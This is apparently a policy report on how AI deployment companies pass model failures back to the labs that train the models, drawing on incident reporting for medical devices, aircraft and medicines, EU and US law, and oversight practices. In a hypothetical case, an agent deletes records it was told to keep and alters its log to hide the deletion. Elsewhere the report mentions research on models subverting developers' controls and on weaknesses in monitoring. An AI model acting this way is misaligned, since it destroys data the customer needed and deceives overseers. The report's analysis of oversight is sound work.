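| Stored business conversations that no system has flagged | Already missing in practice | Very little, because staff normally cannot open them |

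## What must be passed back by law or contract?

If a deployment company's engineers have no reason to report a failure, a law or contract could give them one. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and medicines have dealt with this problem for decades, because other companies often sell, service or operate what they make. The rules on who must be told about a failure first differ a good deal between these industries, and it is not always the maker.

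### Medical devices

In the United States, companies that import medical devices must report certain problems to the manufacturer as well as to the regulator. *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, gives an importer 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. The importer must send the report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a copy to the manufacturer. If a device malfunctioned without hurting anyone, the importer must tell only the manufacturer, also within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

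This rule requires near misses to be reported to the company that can change the design. It also covers malfunctions that an importer discovers while servicing a device. A similar rule for AI could apply to the engineer who found the bank's wrong approvals while working on the agent, but only if it covered financial crime as well as injury.

The manufacturer then has 30 days of its own to report to the FDA, starting when it learns of the event from any source, according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. Under the same regulations, a manufacturer counts as aware once any of its employees knows, so it cannot gain time by leaving a complaint with its service department. An importer's employees work for a different company, so their knowledge does not start the manufacturer's 30 days. A malfunction can therefore take up to 60 days to reach the FDA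 without anyone missing a deadline.

US law does not require every medical device failure to be reported to the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report malfunctions that hurt nobody. US distributors that do not import devices must keep records of incidents but need not send them to anyone.

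European distributors have a broader duty. Article 14 of the EU's medical device regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires them to immediately forward to the manufacturer any complaints from patients, users and health professionals about suspected incidents. An American importer must first judge how dangerous a malfunction would be if it recurred, but a European distributor can leave that to the manufacturer. The European rule probably suits AI better, because an engineer at one customer's site often cannot tell how serious a fault might be elsewhere. However, it would also bring the lab many trivial complaints that someone would have to sort.

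Manufacturers can secure more than this by contract. In *Drafting PMS and vigilance obligations into medical device distribution agreements*, the law firm Taylor Wessing recommends that distributors agree to share contact details for customers and users and to attend meetings with them alongside the manufacturer. Because complaints often contain patients' personal details, the firm also recommends making the manufacturer the "controller" of complaint data, the company legally in charge of how the data are used.

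An AI lab could ask its deployment company for the same terms. If the lab had a right to contact the bank directly, it would no longer depend entirely on what the engineer chose to pass on. Bank clients' identity papers raise the same privacy problem as patients' details, and deciding who may see them is much easier before a failure than after one.

### Aircraft

US airlines report failures to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not to the aircraft's designer. The eCFR's *Subpart V—Records and Reports* lists 17 kinds of failure an airline must report, including fires, false fire warnings and cracks beyond the permitted size. An airline must also report anything else it believes may endanger one of its aircraft. Each report covers a 24-hour period and is due within the next 96 hours. The airline must submit the report even if some details are missing, and send those details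 when it gets them.

Most items on the list are things a crew or mechanic can observe. An airline can report a false fire warning without first deciding whether a design fault caused it. GM's engineers, by contrast, classed stalling as a matter of convenience because they misunderstood its consequences. A comparable list for AI agents might include any action the agent took against an explicit instruction, whether or not an engineer thought the model was to blame.

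The designer has a separate duty to report to the FAA. Under section 21.3 of the federal aviation rules, the company that holds the approval for a design must report any failure in a product it made if it determines that the failure has led to one of a list of dangerous events (rule reproduced by ARSA, 2023, the trade association for aircraft repair stations). The company has 24 hours to report it (copy of the rule at CustomsMobile).

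That deadline is not very strict, because the 24 hours begin only once the company has determined that a reportable failure occurred. Under the process in the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, the company investigates an event before deciding whether to report it, so a slow investigation can delay the report by weeks without missing the deadline. The company also need not report a failure that it determines came from improper maintenance or use. An AI lab with the same exemption could often avoid reporting a failure by attributing it to the customer's instructions.

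These rules connect both the airline and the designer to the regulator, but they don't connect the airline directly to the designer. Airlines often contact the manufacturer anyway, since they need parts and advice on repairs. In April 2024 the FAA added a legal duty, described in its *Significant Part 5 Changes*. The text, in CustomsMobile's *§ 5.57*, applies to companies that must run a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling risks. A company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment must notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard. Interfacing persons are those who contribute to the safety of the company's aviation products and services.

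This is very close to a legal duty to provide safety feedback. A hazard triggers it even if no harm has occurred, and the notice has to go to someone who can act on it. But it sets no deadline and depends on the finder knowing whom to tell, and many of DeployCo's engineers may not know.

### Medicines

Drug companies often have partners that sell their products in other countries or under another name, and the partners' contracts usually set how quickly each must pass on reports of side effects. US law encourages this reporting between companies. Under the FDA's rule for approved drugs, 21 CFR 314.80, a company named on the label as packer or distributor can meet its own reporting duty by sending every report of a serious side effect to the company that holds the approval within five calendar days. If the side effect was both serious and unexpected, the approval holder then has 15 days to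 tell the FDA.

European practice puts more pressure on the approval holder. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices calls for detailed agreements between partners on exchanging safety reports. The holder's time limit starts when its own staff or its contractors first have enough information for a valid report. Serious cases are due within 15 days, so a contractor that takes ten days to pass one on leaves the holder with five. The holder therefore has good reason to write a short deadline into the contract and to check that the contractor meets it.

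This arrangement works without common ownership, which makes it attractive to a lab whose models reach customers through several independent firms. But it requires people to recognize a reportable event. Drug companies can train staff to look for a patient, a medicine and a bad reaction, while AI failures have no equally standard description.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains several of the same elements, but most of its reporting duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes a system's deployer, which uses it, from its provider, which develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

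The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also warn the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep business data for 30 days.

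No deployer has to do any of this yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 26 from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

The list of postponements did not include the provider's own duties. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about how its system performs after sale, which is called post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a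 serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate the incident and take corrective action.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. Their practical force is uncertain because the Omnibus also postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those provisions apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. If that argument fails, the provider must report incidents even though, for now, its customers have no duty under the Act to tell it about them.

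The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, so helping designers is not the main aim of these articles either. An authority that found such a pattern would still need to tell the company that trained the model.

### When the deployment company becomes the provider

A deployment company that builds an agent on a lab's model may be the provider of that agent. Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it puts its name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. When the deployment company is the provider, a customer's report under Article 26 goes to that company, and the Act does not require it to forward the report to the lab.

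Article 25 does require the original provider to give the new one the information and technical access it needs. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what help it will provide. In July 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking these duties. A lab could therefore be fined for telling its deployment company too little, but Article 25 does not require the deployment company to tell the lab anything.

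The lab has its own duties under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the Omnibus did not change that date. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report under the voluntary code of practice should include patterns from post-market monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. Providers can send what they know first and add the rest later.

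Article 55 gives a lab a strong reason to want reports from the field, but it does not oblige anyone to send them. Under the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, labs also consider how to make reporting easier for companies that build on their models, for example by telling them which channels exist. A deployment company can still decline to use those channels unless its contract with the lab requires it to.

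### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts the duty to report on the "frontier developer", the company that trains a very large model. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

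The wrong approvals at the bank fall far below the law's threshold for such an incident. Besides the deception of a developer, the law covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event.

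SB 53 places stricter duties on a developer that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A lab therefore cannot escape these duties by moving its sales to a subsidiary it controls. DeployCo's revenue, for example, would count towards OpenAI's total. But the law does not require the subsidiary to tell the lab about incidents, and it is unclear whether something only a DeployCo engineer knows would count as "discovered" by OpenAI.

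New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline for large developers to 72 hours, but this doesn't help if a report never reaches the developer. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors might usefully compare the lab's incident records with those of its deployment company.

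An engineer at a subsidiary may also lack the protection that the lab's own safety staff have. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for raising concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the act. Most of DeployCo's engineers would probably fall outside this definition, because their job is to make systems work for customers and OpenAI is not their direct employer.

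SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to each person who uses it. The nurses who had stopped suggesting changes because nobody seemed to listen might have valued those updates. The law doesn't require a lab to open the channel to a subsidiary's engineers.

General employment law fills part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It offers less protection to an engineer who reports that a model overlooks instructions, because that fault may not violate any law.

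### An agent that deleted records

A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A German manufacturer uses an agent to sort and rank job applications. A deployment company majority-owned by a lab built the agent on the lab's model and put it into service under the deployment company's name. The manufacturer told the agent to keep rejected applications for six months, in case anyone claimed discrimination. An engineer from the deployment company finds that the agent has deleted 3,000 of them to free up storage. Backups restore all but 40. The engineer removes the agent's permission to delete files, and the agent resumes operation.

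Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the next question is whether the loss is a serious incident. According to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. The last category might apply if one of the 40 applicants needed the file to prove discrimination. If the backups had restored everything, almost certainly no category would apply, even though the model would have disobeyed the same instruction.

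The table assumes that all the postponed duties are in force and that the loss does count as serious.

| Who would have to tell whom | Source of the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer tells a manager | None of these laws; perhaps company policy | None in law |
| The deployment company tells the manufacturer | EU data protection law, if it handles the applications on the manufacturer's behalf | Without undue delay |
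| The manufacturer tells the data protection authority | EU data protection law, unless the loss is unlikely to put applicants' rights at risk | 72 hours where feasible |
| The manufacturer tells the deployment company | AI Act, Article 26 | Immediately |
| The deployment company tells the AI Office | AI Act, Articles 73 and 75 | 15 days |
| **The deployment company tells the lab** | **None of these laws; perhaps a contract** | **None in law** |
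| The lab tells the AI Office | AI Act, Article 55, once it knows | 15 days under the code of practice |
| The lab tells California or New York | No duty, because the loss is nowhere near catastrophic | None |
| The lab warns customers with similar agents | No specific duty in these laws | None |

The AI Office could therefore learn of the deletion before anyone who trained the model. It receives the report because the Omnibus put it in charge of most systems whose provider belongs to the same "undertaking" as the model's maker, which roughly means the same business under common control. OpenAI's majority stake probably places DeployCo in the same undertaking as OpenAI, while Ode's status depends on how much control Anthropic has over it. If the lab and the deployment company were separate undertakings, the report would go to a German authority, which would have to notify the Commission.

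If the manufacturer had put the agent into service under its own name, it would be the provider as well as the deployer, and would report to the German authorities itself. The deployment company would be only a supplier, with no incident to report under Article 73. Where the agent ran matters less than whose name it carried. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell where an incident happened should use the deployer's business location.

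Suppose the agent also altered its log to hide the deletion. Researchers who study deception in AI models would want to see that log. But SB 53 covers only deception of the developer, and this agent deceived the manufacturer, so the lab would probably have no duty to report it even if it knew.

If the manufacturer and its applicants were in Ohio, the EU rules in the table would generally not apply, and little except a contract would require anyone to tell the lab. The lab would need two contracts. The first would require the deployment company to report to the lab, within five days for example, any case in which an agent acted against an explicit instruction. The second, between the deployment company and the customer, would have to let the company share enough detail for the designers to diagnose the failure. Without the second, the deployment company might have to breach its contract with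 the customer to meet its obligations to the lab.

### Does compulsion produce learning?

Designers may still learn very little from a report required by law. Babcock & Wilcox and GM both had legal duties to report defects, but those duties did not prevent either company's failures. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied compulsion more systematically by comparing voluntary car recalls in the United States, which carmakers made on their own initiative, with involuntary ones, which they made under pressure from the regulator.

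Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones, measuring learning as a fall in later involuntary recalls. They attribute the difference at least partly to shallower learning after involuntary recalls. A company that has chosen to admit a fault has some commitment to finding out why it happened, while one acting under orders may concentrate on satisfying the regulator and examine only the part in question.

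One weakness of this measure of learning is that involuntary recalls can fall even if car design does not improve. Suppose a carmaker has ten defects a year. In the first year it recalls four voluntarily and six under pressure, and in the second it recalls seven voluntarily and three under pressure. The company has become better at catching its own defects, but not at designing cars. Companies with good internal investigators may also make more voluntary recalls and need fewer forced ones, in which case some of the difference would reflect the company rather than the type of recall.

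The finding also concerns a different kind of obligation from those in most of the rules for devices, aircraft and medicines. A recall forces a company to admit a defect publicly and pay for the remedy. A device importer that tells a manufacturer about a malfunction admits much less and pays very little, so it has less reason to be defensive. Forwarding a report also takes less thought than finding the cause of a defect, and people can do it adequately even if they are reluctant.

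This suggests that a deployment company should be required to report the facts to the lab, while the lab's designers should have some freedom in how they investigate. A contract can require a DeployCo engineer to report within five days that an agent deleted files it was told to keep, but it can't make an OpenAI researcher curious about why. If every such report automatically led to a penalty or unpaid repair work, the engineer would have a reason to describe the deletion as a storage problem.

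## Which safeguards keep failures reaching researchers?

Other industries have developed safeguards against the losses that a contract cannot prevent, and AI labs already use parts of several of them.

### Rotation and joint visits

Logs leave out whatever nobody thought to record, which is one reason the designers of the factory machines had to see most faults on site. A lab can partly make up for this by moving people in both directions. A researcher might spend a week at a bank every quarter, and a deployment engineer might work at the lab between projects, so that each would know whom to call about the next failure.

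The evidence for rotation comes mainly from those factory studies and from Microsoft's transfers of staff from Redmond to Hyderabad. Neither compared teams that rotated with teams that did not. Rotation also takes a lot of research time. If 20 researchers each spent one week a quarter with customers, the lab would lose 80 weeks of research a year, nearly two people's full-time work. The lab could lose less time by sending a researcher only when it cannot explain a failure from its log. That rule would miss failures nobody on site has recognized, so the lab would also want to make a few visits that are not prompted by a known failure.

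Leaving one engineer at a site for years also has a drawback. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses rotating the outside evaluators who inspect AI labs so that they do not grow too close to the company, but each new evaluator then has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Similarly, an engineer who has spent two years at one bank may have come to accept the agent's odd behavior, while a replacement would need weeks to learn how the bank keeps its ownership records. Two engineers whose postings overlap would avoid some of both problems.

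Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced regular visits to customers by the people who train its models. The closest arrangement that a lab has published is in an OpenAI job advertisement, *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*. These engineers join the in-house teams that serve particular customers, and OpenAI wants them to turn failures into lasting product requirements, "not one-off fixes". But they build the software around the models and don't train the models. Travel is optional and typically takes less than 10% of their time, so they mostly learn about the customer's workplace from colleagues.

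### One record, with an owner for every entry

No one at Babcock & Wilcox was responsible for answering the question about cooling water, and it had no deadline. Weapons engineers address this problem with a procedure called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). The US Department of Defense formally established it in 1985, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work. The department's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* describes the purpose of FRACAS as using failure data promptly to produce corrective actions that prevent failures from recurring.

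The contents list in SAI Global's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995), a reseller's entry for the same document, gives the main steps. At the bank, they might work like this:

1. **Reporting.** The engineer opens an entry when the wrong approvals come to light. It includes the logs, the model version, the tools the agent used and the extra rule that now blocks such approvals.
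2. **Analysis.** A named person at the lab owns the entry and looks for the cause with the engineer, by an agreed date.
3. **Verification.** Somebody confirms that the failure is real by making it happen again. With an AI model this means running the same files several times.
4. **Corrective action.** The designers change the training or a safeguard, and the owner warns other banks with similar agents.
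5. **Close-out.** The owner closes the entry after the new model has handled shared ownership correctly on files it has not seen before, and after telling the first bank whether it still needs its extra rule.

The last step makes the most difference. In an ordinary project tracker, the engineer would close the problem when the extra rule worked. *FRACAS (Failure Reporting Analysis Corrective Action System)*, from the software vendor Tractian's glossary, explains that a FRACAS entry stays open until somebody has carried out the corrective action and confirmed that it works. The extra rule would protect the bank in the meantime, while the search for a cause continued.

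The military handbook also provides for a Failure Review Board. A lab and its deployment company could set up a joint board with the authority to settle disputes about who should act. The board would also need to look for links between entries, which GM's staff failed to do.

FRACAS suits a corporate split because the Department of Defense designed it for work by outside contractors. Its long use shows that separate companies can run such a procedure, but not how many failures it prevents. The lab would do most of the work. If 300 deployment engineers each opened two entries a month and spent half an hour on each, they would need 300 hours a month, or about two full-time people. If the lab's designers investigated one entry in twenty and spent four days on each, they would need 120 working days a month, or about six full-time people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a shared failure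 record with its deployment company.

### Reviews before launch and after failure

Google has long separated the job of running its software from the job of writing it. Its site reliability engineers keep services such as search and email working, while other engineers develop most of the code. Much of Google's book on this system, *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), concerns how to make developers feel the consequences of failures in use.

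Before a reliability team takes over a service, it examines how the service could fail and whether staff would notice. The developers have to fix serious weaknesses first, or keep running the service themselves. Google also aims to limit routine operational work to half of a reliability engineer's time. If a service causes more work than that, the developers take back the excess. Faults are harder for developers to ignore when they have to spend a night dealing with them than when they only receive a report.

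OpenAI could copy this by making its own staff maintain any workaround that DeployCo's engineers installed because of a model fault. That might work well for faults that cause constant trouble, but it would do little about the wrong approvals, because the extra rule takes almost no work to maintain.

After a serious failure, Google's engineers write a postmortem that records what happened, why, and who will change what. They call it blameless because they assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data, so nobody has to volunteer that a failure was serious. A deployment company could require a short postmortem whenever an engineer works around the model's behaviour in a task that could cause harm. Without blame, the engineer would have less reason to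 describe a wrong approval as a problem with the customer's data.

The evidence is mostly Google's own account of its success, without a comparison group. Reliability engineers and developers also share an employer, and an outage is much easier to notice than a badly checked client. OpenAI published a postmortem on the GPT-4o update and Anthropic published one on its three faults of 2025, but both concerned the labs' own services. Neither lab has published one about a failure that a deployment engineer found at a customer's site, and the customer would probably have to agree to publication.

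### Reports outside the chain of command

Some engineers who recognize a failure won't tell their manager, because reporting it would embarrass the customer or delay the project. They may be more willing to tell an outside body. The best-known example of outside reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976.

The system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington. The pilots told their company, but according to a NASA briefing (2021), it had no way to share the information with other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A second bank using the same model without the extra rule is in a similar position to the TWA crew.

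The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules. NASA's staff remove identifying details, analyse the reports and send out warnings. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule forbids the agency from using these reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

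NASA calls the system confidential, which is different from anonymous. Reporters give their names, and an analyst can contact them with questions before removing the names from the record. This follow-up matters for AI because a designer could learn almost nothing from a one-line anonymous report about a wrong approval.

People trust NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) enough to use it. NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, though that figure does not show how many crashes the reports prevented. NASA also runs a version for railways, described in its *Supporting Statement*, so the idea is in use in at least one other industry.

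The cost can be modest. Linda Connell, then director of the aviation system, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, though funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising. Expertise is harder to find. The analysts' combined flying time exceeds 175,000 hours, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Overview*. An AI equivalent would need people who understand both how labs train models and how banks check their clients, and few people do.

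Removing names also protects people less when there are few projects. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only two or three engineers may have built a particular agent for a particular bank, so their managers could easily guess who wrote the report. The outside body might have to hold reports until several customers had sent similar ones, and the fault would continue in the meantime.

### Proposals for AI incident reporting

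The aviation system has influenced several proposals for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. The report calls for an adverse-event reporting system mainly to give governments data for judging the costs and benefits of regulation. Totals and categories could be enough for that, but designers need the details of individual cases.

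*Beyond Training* (2026) draws two further lessons from aviation, based partly on work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis. Reporting should be separate from liability, and separate organizations should operate a system, regulate it and investigate its failures. According to the paper, when these three roles are not separated, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. By this standard, a deployment company should not be the only investigator of failures in the agents it builds.

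*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) focuses on what counts as an incident. It cites the nuclear industry, where operators must report an event that could have disabled a backup safety system, even if the system kept working and nobody needed it. For AI, it proposes counting an event as an incident if it weakens a claim in the argument that a system is safe. For example, a model helping a novice to design and spread malware would count if its developer had claimed that it posed no unacceptable cyber risk.

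That test could also work well for ordinary failures, although the proposal is about national security. Suppose the lab had told banks that its agent checks every listed owner. One wrong approval would contradict that claim, whether or not the client turned out to be a criminal. An engineer would need to know what the lab had claimed, but would not have to judge how much harm might follow.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that existing AI incident databases are voluntary and use different definitions. It also cites earlier research that found no standard report formats, assessment procedures or incentives to disclose. Of these gaps, the lack of incentives matters most for the engineer at the bank, who could fill in a standard form in ten minutes but may have no reason to.

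*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers criteria for comparing official reporting arrangements, including whether an official channel exists, whether reporting is compulsory, whether it covers near misses, whether institutions share the reports they receive, and whether there are public records of how they handled specific incidents. These criteria are useful for governments, but a country could meet all five without any report reaching the people who trained the model, so a lab would still need its own way to get reports from real-world use to them.

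### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The published plans do not cover work at customers' sites, so the assessors may not be well placed to notice whether reports from customers reach the designers.

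A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine "internal deployment", which here means OpenAI's own use of its models, not DeployCo's work. METR will study a large training run and OpenAI's monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work with OpenAI's alignment evaluations and transcripts from earlier training and testing.

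Even this access is disputed. In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced its scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

The assessors also cannot serve as a confidential channel for deployment engineers. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships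 over time.

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors check whether warnings about a lab's internal agents reach the right people and get a proper review. A later assessment could check the same for reports from DeployCo by choosing some workarounds at customers' sites and tracing whether any designer heard about the cause. This could be a small project. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A study of customers' sites would also need the customers' permission, which the existing agreements were not written to obtain.

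### Protection for people who report

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for violating policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his job.

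It is unclear from the public facts which account is right. The case is weak evidence about deployment, because the three researchers did not work in deployment and the known dispute is about sharing information outside the company, not reporting a customer's failure to a designer. It does show that a lab and its staff can disagree seriously about what an employee may tell an evaluator the lab has brought in. Deployment engineers face a harder version of this problem because they know customers' secrets as well as the lab's. The researchers said they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, engineers elsewhere in the group may also have become more cautious, whatever OpenAI intended.

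Written permission would help deployment engineers report failures to the lab. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts with outside evaluators include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within an agreed scope. OpenAI, DeployCo and the customer could make deployment engineers a similar promise. It would list the details an engineer may always send to the lab, such as the model version, the instruction the agent ignored and an invented example of the mistake. Anything else would need the customer's consent. The lawyers would have to agree on the list before the project began, which might delay some contracts by a few weeks.

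This would fill a gap in the legal protections for whistleblowers, but it would not stop a manager from giving duller projects to an engineer who reports failures. Employees can often prove a dismissal but not a slow loss of good assignments, so the lab would need to periodically compare the careers of people who report failures with those of their colleagues.

### Pay and authority

An engineer with full legal protection may still have no time to write a report. The simplest remedy is for the lab to pay the deployment company for those hours at the rate a customer would pay, since the lab gains more from a good report than any one bank does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether its deployment company rewards safety reports.

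A bonus for each report would be a mistake, because engineers would report trivial faults or split one fault into five reports. Paying only for reports that lead to a change in the model would discourage reports of uncertain or difficult failures, which designers may need most. Paying engineers for time spent on reporting avoids both problems, although a manager would have to check that they used the time properly.

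Some failures are too serious to let the agent keep running during an investigation, so someone needs the authority to stop it. Google handles the equivalent decision with an error budget. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, developers stop all releases except urgent fixes until the service is reliable again. Product managers and reliability engineers agree on the limit in advance, so they don't have to argue about it during a crisis.

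A bank and its deployment company could agree to suspend the agent's power to approve clients if it overlooked owners in more than one file in a thousand. The agent could still prepare files for a person to approve. But to estimate the error rate, specialists would have to recheck a random sample. If the true error rate is 3 in 1,000, the chance that a sample contains no errors at all is:

P(no errors) = 0.997ⁿ, where n is the number of files they recheck

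A check of 500 files has about a 22% chance of missing a fault that occurs at three times the agreed limit. Checking 1,500 files reduces that chance to about 1%. At ten minutes a file, the larger sample would take 250 hours, which a bank might accept before launch and after each new model but probably not every week.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, which gives its own safety staff a way to act on a warning. There is no public sign that a deployment company's engineers can trigger such a block, or that either lab lets them suspend an agent against a customer's wishes.

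### Measures a lab could publish

Outsiders could judge these safeguards much better if labs published a few figures, most obviously the number of reports per thousand deployments. But a higher number could mean that the model fails more or that people report more, and organizations tend to choose the more favorable explanation. NASA called its 2023 increase in reports a sign of "a healthy safety culture". The Air Charter Safety Foundation found a decrease encouraging in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, but said it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

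Both readings may be correct, but the raw counts cannot confirm either. NASA measured its 52% rise from 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. The foundation received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. A lab should publish both numbers, because otherwise several engineers reporting the same fault will look like several faults. The report rate also depends on what counts as a deployment. If a company counts each customer as one deployment, twelve reports from 200 customers is a rate of 60 per thousand. If it starts counting each customer's two agents separately, the rate falls to 30 with no change in the number of reports or customers.

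The time a lab takes to diagnose reported failures would show whether it acts on what it receives. The usual average leaves out failures that nobody has diagnosed. If a lab receives ten reports, diagnoses six in five days each, and leaves four open for 200 days, its published average is five days. Diagnosing one of the old cases would then raise the average to about 33 days, making the lab look worse even though it had made progress. The share of all reports diagnosed within 30 and 90 days would be a fairer measure. The count should start when someone at the customer's site finds the failure, because a report may spend a month at the deployment company before it reaches the lab.

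The share of reports answered matters because people stop reporting when nobody replies, as some of the nurses did. Automatic acknowledgements would raise this share to 100%, so a lab should count a reply only if it gives the cause of the failure or a reason for not investigating. The lab could also ask the engineers whether the reply was useful.

| Measure | How it could mislead | What to publish with it |
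|---|---|---|
| Reports per thousand deployments | It rises when people report more, even if failures do not increase | Separate counts of reports and failures, and a fixed definition of a deployment |
| Days to diagnosis | It leaves out unsolved cases and time before the report arrived | Share of all reports diagnosed within 30 and 90 days of discovery |
| Share of reports answered | Automatic replies count as answers | Share with a cause or a reason, and the engineers' own ratings |
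| Share of workarounds that the lab knows about | Customers who refuse an audit drop out | Number of customers who refused, and the margin of error |

The last measure comes closest to showing whether a split has reduced safety feedback, because it includes failures that nobody reported. An auditor would take a random sample of workarounds from customers' change records and look for each in the lab's failure record. If 12 of 100 appeared there, the true share of workarounds on record would probably be between about 6% and 20%. The auditor would need to read the code itself, because engineers who knew about the audit could stop labelling their fixes as workarounds.
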